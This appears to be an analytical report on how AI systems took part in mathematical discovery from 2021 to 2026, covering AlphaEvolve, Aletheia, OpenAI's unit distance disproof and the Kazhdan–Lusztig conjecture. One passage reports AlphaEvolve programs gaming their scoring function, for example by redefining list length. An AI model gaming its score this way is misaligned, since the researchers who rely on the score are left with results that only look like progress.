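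They used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite computer programs. A fixed scoring function rates what each program produces, and the models build on the best programs in the next round. People wrote the scoring function, which averaged the d-invariant over all n from 10 to 50. They also gave the system the best known values and asked it for a general construction instead of a search.

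After several hours, the d-invariants still seemed to grow in proportion to n. The team left the system running overnight, and it produced a program that did much better. The run evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs, and the language-model output cost about $70 at public prices. When n = 2ᵐ, the new d-invariant is m · 2ᵐ⁻¹. This gives 32 for 16 cards, compared with 28 from the old construction, and 5,120 for 1,024 cards, compared with 2,044.

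The program was long, and much of it did nothing. The mathematicians located the part that mattered and saw that it simply wrote each position in binary and reversed the digits. With eight cards, position 1 (001) gets card 4 (100), and position 3 (011) gets card 6 (110). They then proved that the interval between this shuffle and the same shuffle read backwards is a hypercube of dimension m · 2ᵐ⁻¹, within a constant factor of the largest possible. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve for a hypercube, but the team suspected one because of their experience with d-invariants.

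AlphaEvolve contributed more here than the network did to the knot theorem. The network's output pointed to three inputs, whereas AlphaEvolve produced an explicit construction that turned out to work for every power of 2. The mathematicians had found the same pair of shuffles for n = 8 themselves, without noticing the rule.

But programs that used digit reversal had appeared earlier in the run and were dropped because they scored badly when n was not a power of 2. A slightly different scoring function would have kept them. So the system kept whatever scored well and had no way to recognise that the rule was interesting. Libedinsky (2026), in *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI*, similarly credits the system with suggesting the structure and the mathematicians with recognising, generalising and proving it.

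### Lehmer's problem and a shared loop

In October 2026 another DeepMind team described a much closer collaboration. The Mahler measure of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients is the size of its leading coefficient multiplied by the sizes of its roots outside the unit circle. It is never less than 1. In 1933 Derrick Lehmer asked whether it can be greater than 1 but arbitrarily close to it. The smallest value above 1 found so far is still the one Lehmer found, about 1.17628, from a polynomial of degree 10.

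Systematic searches had stopped at degree 180. In *Breaking the high-degree barrier in Lehmer's problem with a human-AI discovery loop*, Chervonyi, Gukov and Luong (2026) searched 824 even degrees up to 2,000. They connected Gemini to a coding environment and to Google's computing clusters. The agent wrote search programs, launched them and analysed the results together with a researcher. The searches matched 85 published values and improved 6.

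The best polynomials had hundreds of terms, but their coefficients repeated in short blocks. Multiplying by a suitable cyclotomic polynomial, whose Mahler measure is 1, cancels the repeated blocks and leaves the measure unchanged. At degree 188, this leaves only seven terms. Almost all the results from degree 30 upwards simplified in this way, nearly always to versions of one two-variable polynomial that Boyd had studied in 1981. The team turned this into a method that gives a polynomial with measure below about 1.2554 for every even degree from 12 to 2,000, though it does not settle Lehmer's question.

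The paper doesn't identify who saw the pattern. It reports that inspecting the polynomials "revealed a striking pattern", and its discussion credits "human and AI researchers" together. Shared credit may well be accurate, since ideas in a long conversation often have no single owner. But it makes the work harder to grade than the hypercube search, even though the AI did much more of the engineering here. An interaction card would make grading easier.

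Here are the five questions for all of these cases, with FirstProof as the result from a single prompt:

| | Knot theorem (2021) | Bruhat hypercubes (January 2026) | Lehmer's problem (October 2026) | Aletheia on FirstProof (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the problem | Mathematicians | Mathematicians | Researchers, from the literature | The challenge's organisers |
| Chose the data or representation | Mathematicians | Mathematicians chose the d-invariant and scoring function; AlphaEvolve chose the constructions | Researchers and AI together | Organisers worded the problems; Aletheia chose the approach |
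| Intervened during the run | Mathematicians, repeatedly | Nobody overnight; people changed tools and prompts between runs | A researcher, throughout | Nobody |
| Selected the outputs | Mathematicians | The score, then mathematicians | An automatic leaderboard, then researchers and AI | Aletheia's own checks, then people choosing between two runs |
| Checked them | Mathematicians, by proof | Mathematicians, by proof | Software for individual polynomials; proofs for the general claims | At least two mathematicians per problem |

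The first three fail the Birch Test's Automatic criterion, and the test does not really apply to FirstProof, where the AI stated no conjecture. The table distinguishes the cases better than the test does. It shows that Aletheia worked alone for the whole run, but that people chose the problem in every case.

### What people still do in the loop

These four projects are unusually well documented, and other users may work differently. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 senior mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe who used AlphaEvolve on their own problems for three months. The participants created more than 2,300 experiments, around 200 each. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to the development team and logged every experiment. They list the hypercube paper among the study's publications.

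The mathematicians spent much of their effort working out what to ask for. Bäuerle and colleagues use the term "intentmaking" for finding out what one wants from an experiment by running it and seeing what goes wrong. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. Counting planes gave the system too little guidance, because most changes to a program left the count the same. The participant and the team discussed giving partial credit for planes that cut most of the edges, but the participant pointed out that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all.

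Participants also had to catch cheating. One program redefined what "length" meant for a list, which improved its score without solving anything. One user said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". An automatic critic caught many common tricks before a run started, but new ones kept appearing.

This is good evidence of what people do with AlphaEvolve, but weaker evidence that they have to do it. AlphaEvolve cannot start without a problem statement, an initial program and a scoring function, so somebody has to supply an objective. The study did not compare it with an agent that writes and revises its own objective. AlphaEvolve's developers also ran the study, gave participants direct support and did not limit their computing budget.

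*Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery* (Xia, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of necessity directly for one result. A Latin square is an n × n grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Each symbol's positions in two rows are some number of columns apart, and the sum of these numbers over all symbols is the distance between the rows. In a perfectly balanced square, this distance is n(n + 1)/3 for every pair of rows. If n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, that is not a whole number, so perfect balance is impossible.

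Over five days and about fifteen sessions, a researcher worked with an agent running Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for a general formula for certain permutations that produce perfectly balanced squares, but made no progress. The researcher then changed the question to how small the total imbalance can be when perfect balance is impossible.

For n = 13 the ideal distance is 60⅔. Each of the 78 pairs of rows must miss it by at least ⅓, so the total imbalance is at least 26. The best square the agent's search found had 69.3. Investigating this gap, the agent noticed that every distance it had calculated was even, then found a short proof that they always are. The closest possible distances are therefore 60 and 62, not 61. The average over all pairs must be 60⅔, so the best arrangement has 52 pairs at 60 and 26 at 62, for a total of 69⅓. In general the minimum is at least 4n(n − 1)/9. The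 agent got from the new question to a proof in about an hour, but a review by other AI models and the later work in Lean each exposed an error.

Xia and colleagues conclude that without the agent, the even distances would probably have gone unnoticed, and that without human steering, the research would have remained stuck. The first claim seems doubtful, because anyone who printed a table of the distances would have a good chance of noticing that they were all even, and the proof takes only a few lines. The human's change of question looks like the more important contribution, and it fits this report's definition of insight. But the only evidence that it required a person is that the agent did not suggest it first. Nobody reran the project with the agent instructed to propose better questions, or with one of the much stronger models available by late 2026.

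### Ten Erdős problems that were not open

The fifth question, who checked, usually means who checked that the proof is correct. Whether the result is new is a separate question. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a database of the hundreds of problems Erdős left unsolved, in which "open" means only that Bloom is not aware of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that this badly misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had not known about them.

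Finding a forgotten solution is useful, and for a working mathematician it may be just as good as a new one, but it is a discovery about the literature. The announcement misstated what had been found, and checking the database would not have exposed the mistake because the database was its source.

Aletheia's results suggest how common this is. In December 2025 the DeepMind team ran it on the 700 problems then marked open, and Feng and colleagues published the failures as well as the successes:

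- Aletheia returned 212 possible solutions, and experts could give a definite verdict on 200.
- Of those 200, 137 were wrong.
- Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.
- The remaining 13 answered the real question.

Nine of those 13 were already in the literature. Aletheia identified an existing solution for five and rediscovered the other four. One of these was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised they had solved an Erdős problem. Only the other four solutions appeared to be new, and two of them were partial.

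The success rate is for a model from November 2025, so it is weak evidence about current systems. The duplicates are more informative about the problems, many of which were open because few people had looked at them. A Lean certificate would not have caught the duplicates, since it doesn't show whether someone proved the theorem decades ago. The team searched Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had copied the four rediscovered solutions, but they could not rule out that the model had learned them during training.

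### Four thousand questions, or one

Suppose mathematicians give one system 4,000 open questions, and its owners publish the 60 answers it gets right. A second system chooses a single question itself, answers it and stops. Which system is better evidence of autonomous discovery?

The first is clearly better evidence of the ability to prove things, because it has 60 successes and the system could not choose easy questions. But readers also need to know about the other 3,940, since the published proofs would look the same whether the success rate was 60 out of 4,000 (1.5%) or 60 out of 80 (75%). A low rate matters much more if experts have to read all the failures than if software can easily discard them. Either way, this is evidence about getting from a question to a proof, not about whether the system could have thought of the questions.

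The second system covers a longer stretch, but one success proves very little. It might test whether the digits of 7⁵⁰⁰⁰ add up to a multiple of 11. Probably nobody has ever asked this, and a computer can answer it in a moment. The result would be new, correct and produced completely autonomously, but no one would care. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* anticipates something like this on a larger scale, a separate "AI mathematics" that people may find uninteresting. And if the owners ran the second system 4,000 times and published the best result, they would still have chosen the question, only afterwards.

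The second design could still provide the stronger evidence of autonomous discovery. Its owners would have to fix the number of runs in advance and publish every question it picked. Mathematicians could then rate those questions mixed in with their colleagues' questions, without knowing which were which. This procedure would be close to the 2024 version of the Birch Test, except that it would test whether the questions are worth answering as well as whether they look human.

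## Was proof the bottleneck?

AI systems have proved hundreds of open conjectures, so proof no longer needs people in every case. After 2021, it was natural to argue that machines were not automating mathematical discovery, because neural networks had made patterns easy to find but trained people still had to prove that a pattern always holds. A process can go no faster than its slowest stage, so finding patterns more easily would not speed up discovery much, and people would stay in charge of it. The AI proofs have since overturned this argument, but it is less clear whether it was a good one in 2021, or whether the systems that produced the proofs showed any insight.

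### The arithmetic of a slow stage

Suppose one stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel computers in 1967.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 spent finding a pattern, 60 proving it and 20 on everything else. Finding the pattern 100 times faster would cut the total to 80.2 days, making the project about 1.25 times faster. Finding it instantly would only cut the total to 80. If proof also became 100 times faster, the project would take 20.8 days, a speed-up of about 4.8, and everything else would take up about 96% of the remaining time.

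The 2021 argument looks sound with numbers like these, but the formula assumes that each stage involves a fixed amount of work, which often isn't true in mathematics. In the knot project, a quick test on specially built knots exposed a false conjecture. Suppose half of the 60 days of proof would normally be spent trying to prove false statements, and quick tests catch all of them. The project would then take 50.2 days, so faster pattern work would double the project's speed without any improvement in proving.

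Extra conjectures can also go unproved. If people can prove five conjectures a year, giving them a thousand instead of ten still produces five theorems a year, though they can pick the five they like best.

A bigger problem is that the time a stage takes is a poor measure of how much insight it needs. Poincaré's realisation on the bus took a moment. A proof might take 60 days because it needs a deep idea, or because it needs a lot of calculation. So even if proof was the bottleneck in 2021, that shows only that people were still necessary, not that the insight was in their part of the work. A faster prover may or may not have any insight.

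### Patterns that waited for a proof

If machines had made patterns easy to find while proofs stayed hard, unproved patterns should have accumulated. They did, and the algebra half of the 2021 work added a conjecture that nobody could prove at the time.

The best-known example is the murmurations of elliptic curves. An elliptic curve comes from an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. For each prime p, one can count the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. Subtracting this count from p gives a number called a_p. In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged a_p over many curves with the same rank, which measures how plentiful a curve's rational solutions are, and with similar conductors, which measure its complexity. The averages rose and fell as p increased, in waves that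 reminded people of flocks of starlings. The discovery grew out of experiments in which machine learning predicted a curve's rank from its a_p values. Number theorists had studied these values for decades without noticing the waves.

The first proofs came in 2023, when Nina Zubrilina showed that the same kind of wave appears in a family of modular forms, functions closely related to elliptic curves, and gave an exact formula for its shape. This larger family is easier to handle because a known trace formula computes averages over all of it at once. In 2025 Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland worked out the wave for elliptic curves ordered by the size of their coefficients. The waves in the original plots, which group curves by conductor, were still unproved then, though mathematicians had begun proving theorems about related patterns within about a year of the discovery.

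The Ramanujan Machine, a project at the Technion in Israel, produced patterns in much greater numbers. Its programs compute a constant such as e or π to many digits, evaluate a huge number of continued fractions, and report any that match. One of its early formulas was

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

People soon proved many of the early formulas, while others stayed open, including some for less familiar constants.

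Machines have cleared part of this backlog. In 2025 the same group used language models to collect formulas for π from a very large number of papers, then used a symbolic algorithm to prove that most of these formulas were related. Many came from a single underlying object. Proving one formula can therefore prove a whole cluster, so fewer separate proofs were needed than the number of unproved formulas suggested.

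This backlog is evidence that proof lagged behind pattern finding in the early 2020s. It is weaker evidence that proof was the bottleneck for mathematics as a whole, because most open problems did not come from pattern-finding machines, and many had been stated precisely for decades.

The first AI systems to attack such statements changed little. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, searched a certain eight-dimensional grid for large sets of points with no three in a line, which a computer could check, and found a larger one than any known before. In 2024 AlphaProof, working with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, all of which had known answers. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then wrote its proofs in Lean, taking up to three days on some problems.

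### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Nine points spaced 1 apart in a row have eight such pairs, and nine points in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing have twelve. A large square grid has about 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, two points are at distance 1 whenever the horizontal and vertical steps between them, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = 25. There are 12 ways to do this, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−4, 3), so nearly every point in a large grid has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√65 there are 16 ways and about 8n pairs. Numbers with many suitable prime factors allow even more, but they also need a bigger grid. The best trade-off gives

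n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs for some constant c. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero.

Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, meaning that no construction could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984. The combinatorialist Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

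OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. It proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of n points, with n arbitrarily large, that have at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and added their own reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

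Each grid point (a, b) can be written as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The step (3, 4) divided by 5 becomes (3 + 4i)/5, which equals (2 + i)/(2 − i). Its length is 1 because 2 + i and 2 − i are mirror images and so have the same length, and it exists because 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Erdős got more steps by using more primes in this one number system.

The AI proof instead keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. A number field is made by adding roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures how much has been added. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors. There are 2^f ways to choose one factor from each pair, and more if higher powers of the factors are allowed. Not every choice corresponds to a number in the field, but with enough choices, many must fall into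 the same class, and dividing one choice by another in that class gives a number of length 1. The number of unit steps therefore grows exponentially with f.

These numbers also have f complex coordinates, so the whole numbers of the field form a regular lattice in a space of f complex dimensions. The construction takes the lattice points in a region of fixed radius and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the ordinary plane. In the fields the proof uses, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a lattice point therefore moves it only a little in the larger space, so it usually stays in the region, while the corresponding point in the plane moves by exactly 1.

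The rest of the proof is counting. There are at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, where A and B don't depend on f. If B is larger than A, the number of unit distances is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which is more than 1. With the invented values A = 100 and B = 110, the power is about 1.02 for every f.

The hard part is finding fields of higher and higher degree for which A and B stay fixed. Number theorists have known how to do this since the 1960s, when Golod and Shafarevich proved that certain infinite towers of fields exist. In the version by Alon and colleagues, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture. Sawin's refinement, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raises the excess to 0.014.

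### How the model was asked, and what people did next

OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a simple query asking whether Erdős was right, followed by hundreds of pages of reasoning. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

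Outsiders have seen only an edited account of that reasoning. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that nobody outside the company knows how often it rewrote the prompt or whether it had specialised the model. The same essay relays a report that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the result from ChatGPT 5.5, which was already public. That makes a specialised model seem less necessary, though anyone who tries later has the advantage of knowing that the problem can be solved.

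Most of the model's reasoning was a search for a counterexample, although nearly all experts believed the conjecture. At one point the model considered that extremal arrangements might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and suggested that this degree is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the account, found that the model ran through a wide range of ideas quickly, then worked quite methodically once it reached the crucial one.

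Human mathematicians made the proof shorter and easier. The original used many primes and had to control them all at once. Sawin saw that a single prime is enough if one allows high powers of its factors, and the argument now takes a few pages. The mathematicians also traced the proof's ingredients to earlier papers that the AI had not cited properly.

Other people then used the idea. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) adapts the construction so that a chosen pattern of points, rather than a single distance, appears unusually often. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) began from a similar plan to use fields of high degree in a question about points and lines. By May 31 there was also a counterexample to the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers, which said roughly that a finite set of numbers must have many different sums or many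 different products. Bloom's *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026) discusses this counterexample together with the unit distance one.

### A new idea, or known methods combined?

Mathematicians agreed that the result was important but not on how original it was. Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Quanta Magazine calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* also describes the result as a clever application of existing ideas, with no genuinely new techniques.

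Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers does not say this is what happened.

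Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size (this last hint came from Sawin). A solver can do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits means 1,024 attempts, which a machine can manage much more easily than a person. On this view, trying many possibilities can replace a fair amount of insight as long as the missing hints are short.

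The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood goes further. She believes that if someone had gathered the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in the time they spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had any reason to gather them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems database, similarly says that a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields could help, and know the right part of class field theory.

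Wood's claim is plausible, but it assumes the experts are told to look for a counterexample, which is a good deal of help and was already Gowers's first hint. Jacob Tsimerman did look for one, using families of fields of bounded degree, and failed. He had considered increasing the degree but found it "a very scary dynamic". Sawin explains why the obvious experiments are discouraging. Repeating Erdős's argument in any fixed suitable field gives essentially the same bound as before, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better.

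The proof contains an insight, even though all of its tools were old. Poincaré's idea on the bus also relied on known geometry. The insight was to fix the primes and let the degree grow, which turned a problem in plane geometry into one that existing number theory could finish. Other people found this approach useful elsewhere. The model may have come to it by trying an enormous number of alternatives, but it also had to recognise which one was worth pursuing. AlphaEvolve had failed to recognise this in the hypercube search.

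The argument about originality returned with each new result. On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra. One was that nonsofic groups exist, meaning groups that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes that step to superhuman patience rather than a profound leap, but Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and many good human papers would also fall into the second group.

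### The release of October 6

Before October 6, the evidence consisted mostly of a few announced successes. That day, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, with some information about how many problems the model had tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing cost and says the repository contains attempt statistics, Lean files and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The other figures below come from three accounts based on that repository: Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).

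| | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 | TechSpot, from OpenAI |
| Problems with a result | 372 | Retraction Watch |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 234 | Leech and colleagues |
| Solved in special cases | 27%, or about 100 | Leech and colleagues |
| With a complete Lean certificate | 42%, or about 156 | Leech and colleagues |
| Counterexamples | 78, or 21% | Leech and colleagues |
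| Average computing per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro | OpenAI |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by October 10 | 3 | Leech and colleagues |
| Others repaired by October 10 | 14 | Leech and colleagues |

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. One exception was the most famous result. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for prime numbers have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. The model proved that none is above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. The proof has a Lean certificate. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The full hypothesis was settled the next month.

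The collection covers many fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to its computer science and combinatorics, lists a faster method for multiplying matrices, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, so Gowers's reason for relief in May did not hold for long. He had expected this, and bet at the time that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away.

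One sign error led to all three withdrawals. It invalidated the argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that manuscript's construction. Another 14 manuscripts were repaired, so the total affected was 17 of 722, or about 2.4%, but this counts only the problems people had found in four days. OpenAI warned in its description of the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". On October 10, more than half of the problems had no complete certificate, and no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended ones. OpenAI kept adding formal proofs, which probably explains the count of about 290 results with Lean code in the later Xena post.

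### What a success rate of 9% shows

The 372 problems are 9.3% of 4,000. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%, and counting only problems that had a complete Lean certificate on October 10 lowers it to about 4%. Aletheia's rate on the Erdős problems in December 2025 was 1.9%, even counting answers that were already in the literature. The comparison is rough because the problem lists differ and the 9.3% includes partial results, but the improvement over ten months was clearly large.

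Success rates also depend heavily on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Neither figure measures how likely the model is to solve an open problem that a mathematician cares about.

A rate of 9.3% also leaves open how much repeated attempts would help. If every problem had an independent 9.3% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts at each would solve 1 − 0.907¹⁰, or about 62%, of them. If the model could solve a particular 9.3% every time and the rest never, ten attempts would solve no more than one. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and running the model again on the same list could show where. Outsiders cannot repeat the October run because the model is not public, though OpenAI did measure how its models' success on the unit distance problem varied with computing time.

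Failed machine attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole run cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem with a result. The cost per problem is much less than a mathematician's annual salary, and many of these problems had stayed open despite more than a year of work.

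AI's failed attempts take up more of people's time if nothing filters them out. In the second round of FirstProof, AI systems together answered six or seven of ten research problems essentially correctly, but Scientific American reports that they also produced "copious amounts of garbage". Wood made the same point about the unit distance proof, which alone can't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

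So by October, proof was no longer something only people could do, but it was still slow for most problems on the list, and more than 3,600 remained without even a partial result. A low success rate is less of an obstacle when attempts are cheap and nobody needs a particular problem solved, so a field can still move quite fast with progress on only 9% of the problems.

The successes also suggest that proof was slow only partly because it was difficult. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, observes that his field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few practitioners that arguably all its problems get too little attention. People choose a few questions and think about them deeply, while the most productive AI systems work through entire lists. If no qualified person has ever spent a month on a problem, its age is weak evidence of how hard it is.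 For such problems, the bottleneck in 2021 was expert attention, which a machine can supply in large quantities even if it is no better than an expert at proving things.

### Answering questions that people had already asked

Each of the roughly 4,000 problems was already an open question before the model saw it. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers of FirstProof, told The Washington Post (2026) that people have a misconception that mathematicians simply pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them. The October run did work rather like that, because people had already supplied the questions. For the unit distance problem, Erdős had even supplied the number that a construction had to beat.

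This limits what the proofs can show about insight, but it doesn't make them routine. A long proof requires choosing many questions that the original problem doesn't mention. Erdős asked about points in the plane. While working on his problem, the model came up with the question of whether there are number fields of growing degree in which a fixed prime keeps splitting, and then found that the literature could answer it. Finding such a question is a small-scale version of the first stage of discovery, inside the proof stage, and a system that could never do it would probably solve very few old problems.

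Choosing the main question is harder to credit to the model, and some evidence suggests that this choice now matters more. After the August results, people found that publicly available models could also prove that nonsofic groups exist, though it helped that they already knew the problem could be solved. thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier to a result is often as simple as asking the right question and letting the model work. If that is even partly right, a person who can guess which questions are both interesting and within reach contributes a lot with a one-sentence prompt.

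Most of the remaining time is spent outside proof, much as in the imaginary project, where everything else grew to 96% of the total. Terence Tao warns that proofs, once scarce, could arrive faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Within three weeks of the October release, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) were asking in *oai-math-revised* for volunteers to rewrite OpenAI's manuscripts so that other mathematicians could understand them.

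## One conjecture followed from 2021 to 2026

One of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release was the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which is roughly the claim that the shape of a certain graph determines a certain polynomial. Davies and colleagues had worked on it in the algebra half of their 2021 paper. They used a neural network to look for patterns and arrived at a new formula and a second, stronger conjecture. Mathematicians then spent five years building on that work before an AI system proved the original conjecture.

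### Permutations, intervals and a polynomial

The conjecture is about permutations of n numbered cards in the Bruhat order, which also appeared in the hypercube search with AlphaEvolve. The length of a permutation is the number of pairs of cards in the wrong order, so 1324 has length 1 and 3412 has length 4. The interval from x to y is everything between them in the Bruhat order. To make it a graph, one draws an arrow from one permutation to another whenever swapping two cards turns the first into the second and increases the length.

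The interval from 1324 to 3412 has ten permutations. Four are one step above the bottom (1342, 1423, 2314 and 3124), and four are two steps above it (1432, 2413, 3142 and 3214). The interval from 1234 to 2341 also has three steps from bottom to top, but it has only eight permutations, and its graph is a cube.

In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig attached a polynomial P to every such pair x and y. Representation theorists, who study the ways symmetries can act, use these polynomials to work out how some very large structures break up into their smallest pieces. The definition is recursive and hard to interpret. The coefficients are never negative, but nobody proved this until 2014, as Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* recounts. Geordie Williamson, who later worked on the 2021 paper, proved it with Ben Elias.

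For a three-step interval, the polynomial always has the form 1 + aq, so there is only one number to find. In the two examples above, the definition comes down to adding (q − 1)ᵈ for every permutation d steps above the bottom and setting the total equal to

q³P(1/q) − P(q) = q³ + aq² − aq − 1.

For the cube, the total is 3(q − 1) + 3(q − 1)² + (q − 1)³ = q³ − 1, so a = 0 and P = 1. For the interval with ten permutations, the total is 4(q − 1) + 4(q − 1)² + (q − 1)³ = q³ + q² − q − 1, so a = 1 and P = 1 + q.

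The interval from 2143 to 4231 also has ten permutations. They are mostly different ones, but the arrows connect them in the same way, and the polynomial is again 1 + q. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that two intervals have the same polynomial whenever they have the same graph once the names of the permutations are erased.

In my examples this is easy to believe, because I only had to count permutations at each level. In longer intervals the terms are no longer all powers of q − 1, and the usual formulas for them depend on which two cards each arrow swaps, information that the bare graph does not record.

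The full conjecture covers Coxeter groups, which are groups generated by reflections, with permutations as the most familiar family. It also allows the two intervals to come from different groups. By 2021 mathematicians had proved it only in special cases. For permutations, the main one was lower intervals, which start from the unshuffled pack. Brenti (2003) already described invariance results as recent in an expository paper, *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*. Burrull, Libedinsky and Plaza (2021), in *Combinatorial invariance conjecture for Ã₂*, proved the conjecture for a group of symmetries of a triangular tiling of the plane. It was the first infinite group where the conjecture was known to hold and the polynomials are not all trivial.

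### What the network picked up

Davies and colleagues took the conjecture as their working hypothesis. In their framework, X is the interval's graph without any names and Y is the polynomial. If the conjecture is true, X determines Y, so there is a function from X to Y that a neural network can try to learn.

They trained a graph neural network on about 24,000 examples. This kind of network repeatedly passes numbers along the arrows, so that each vertex's numbers come to reflect its surroundings. With the whole graph as input, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98% across the coefficients. The team then tried a smaller subgraph that earlier theory had suggested, and the range rose to between 95.6% and 99%. The predictions became accurate enough to be worth interpreting after people chose the subgraph, which shows how much depends on the first stage of discovery.

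Attribution then identified the arrows that mattered most to the predictions. The mathematicians knew which numbers each arrow swapped, so they could sort the important arrows by type. These arrows included unusually many extremal reflections, which are swaps involving the first or last number. The mathematicians had expected swaps of neighbouring numbers to stand out, because the polynomial's definition gives those a special role. The team had never given the network the swap types, and it could not have recovered them from the bare graph. The pattern of extremal reflections persisted when the team retrained the network many times.

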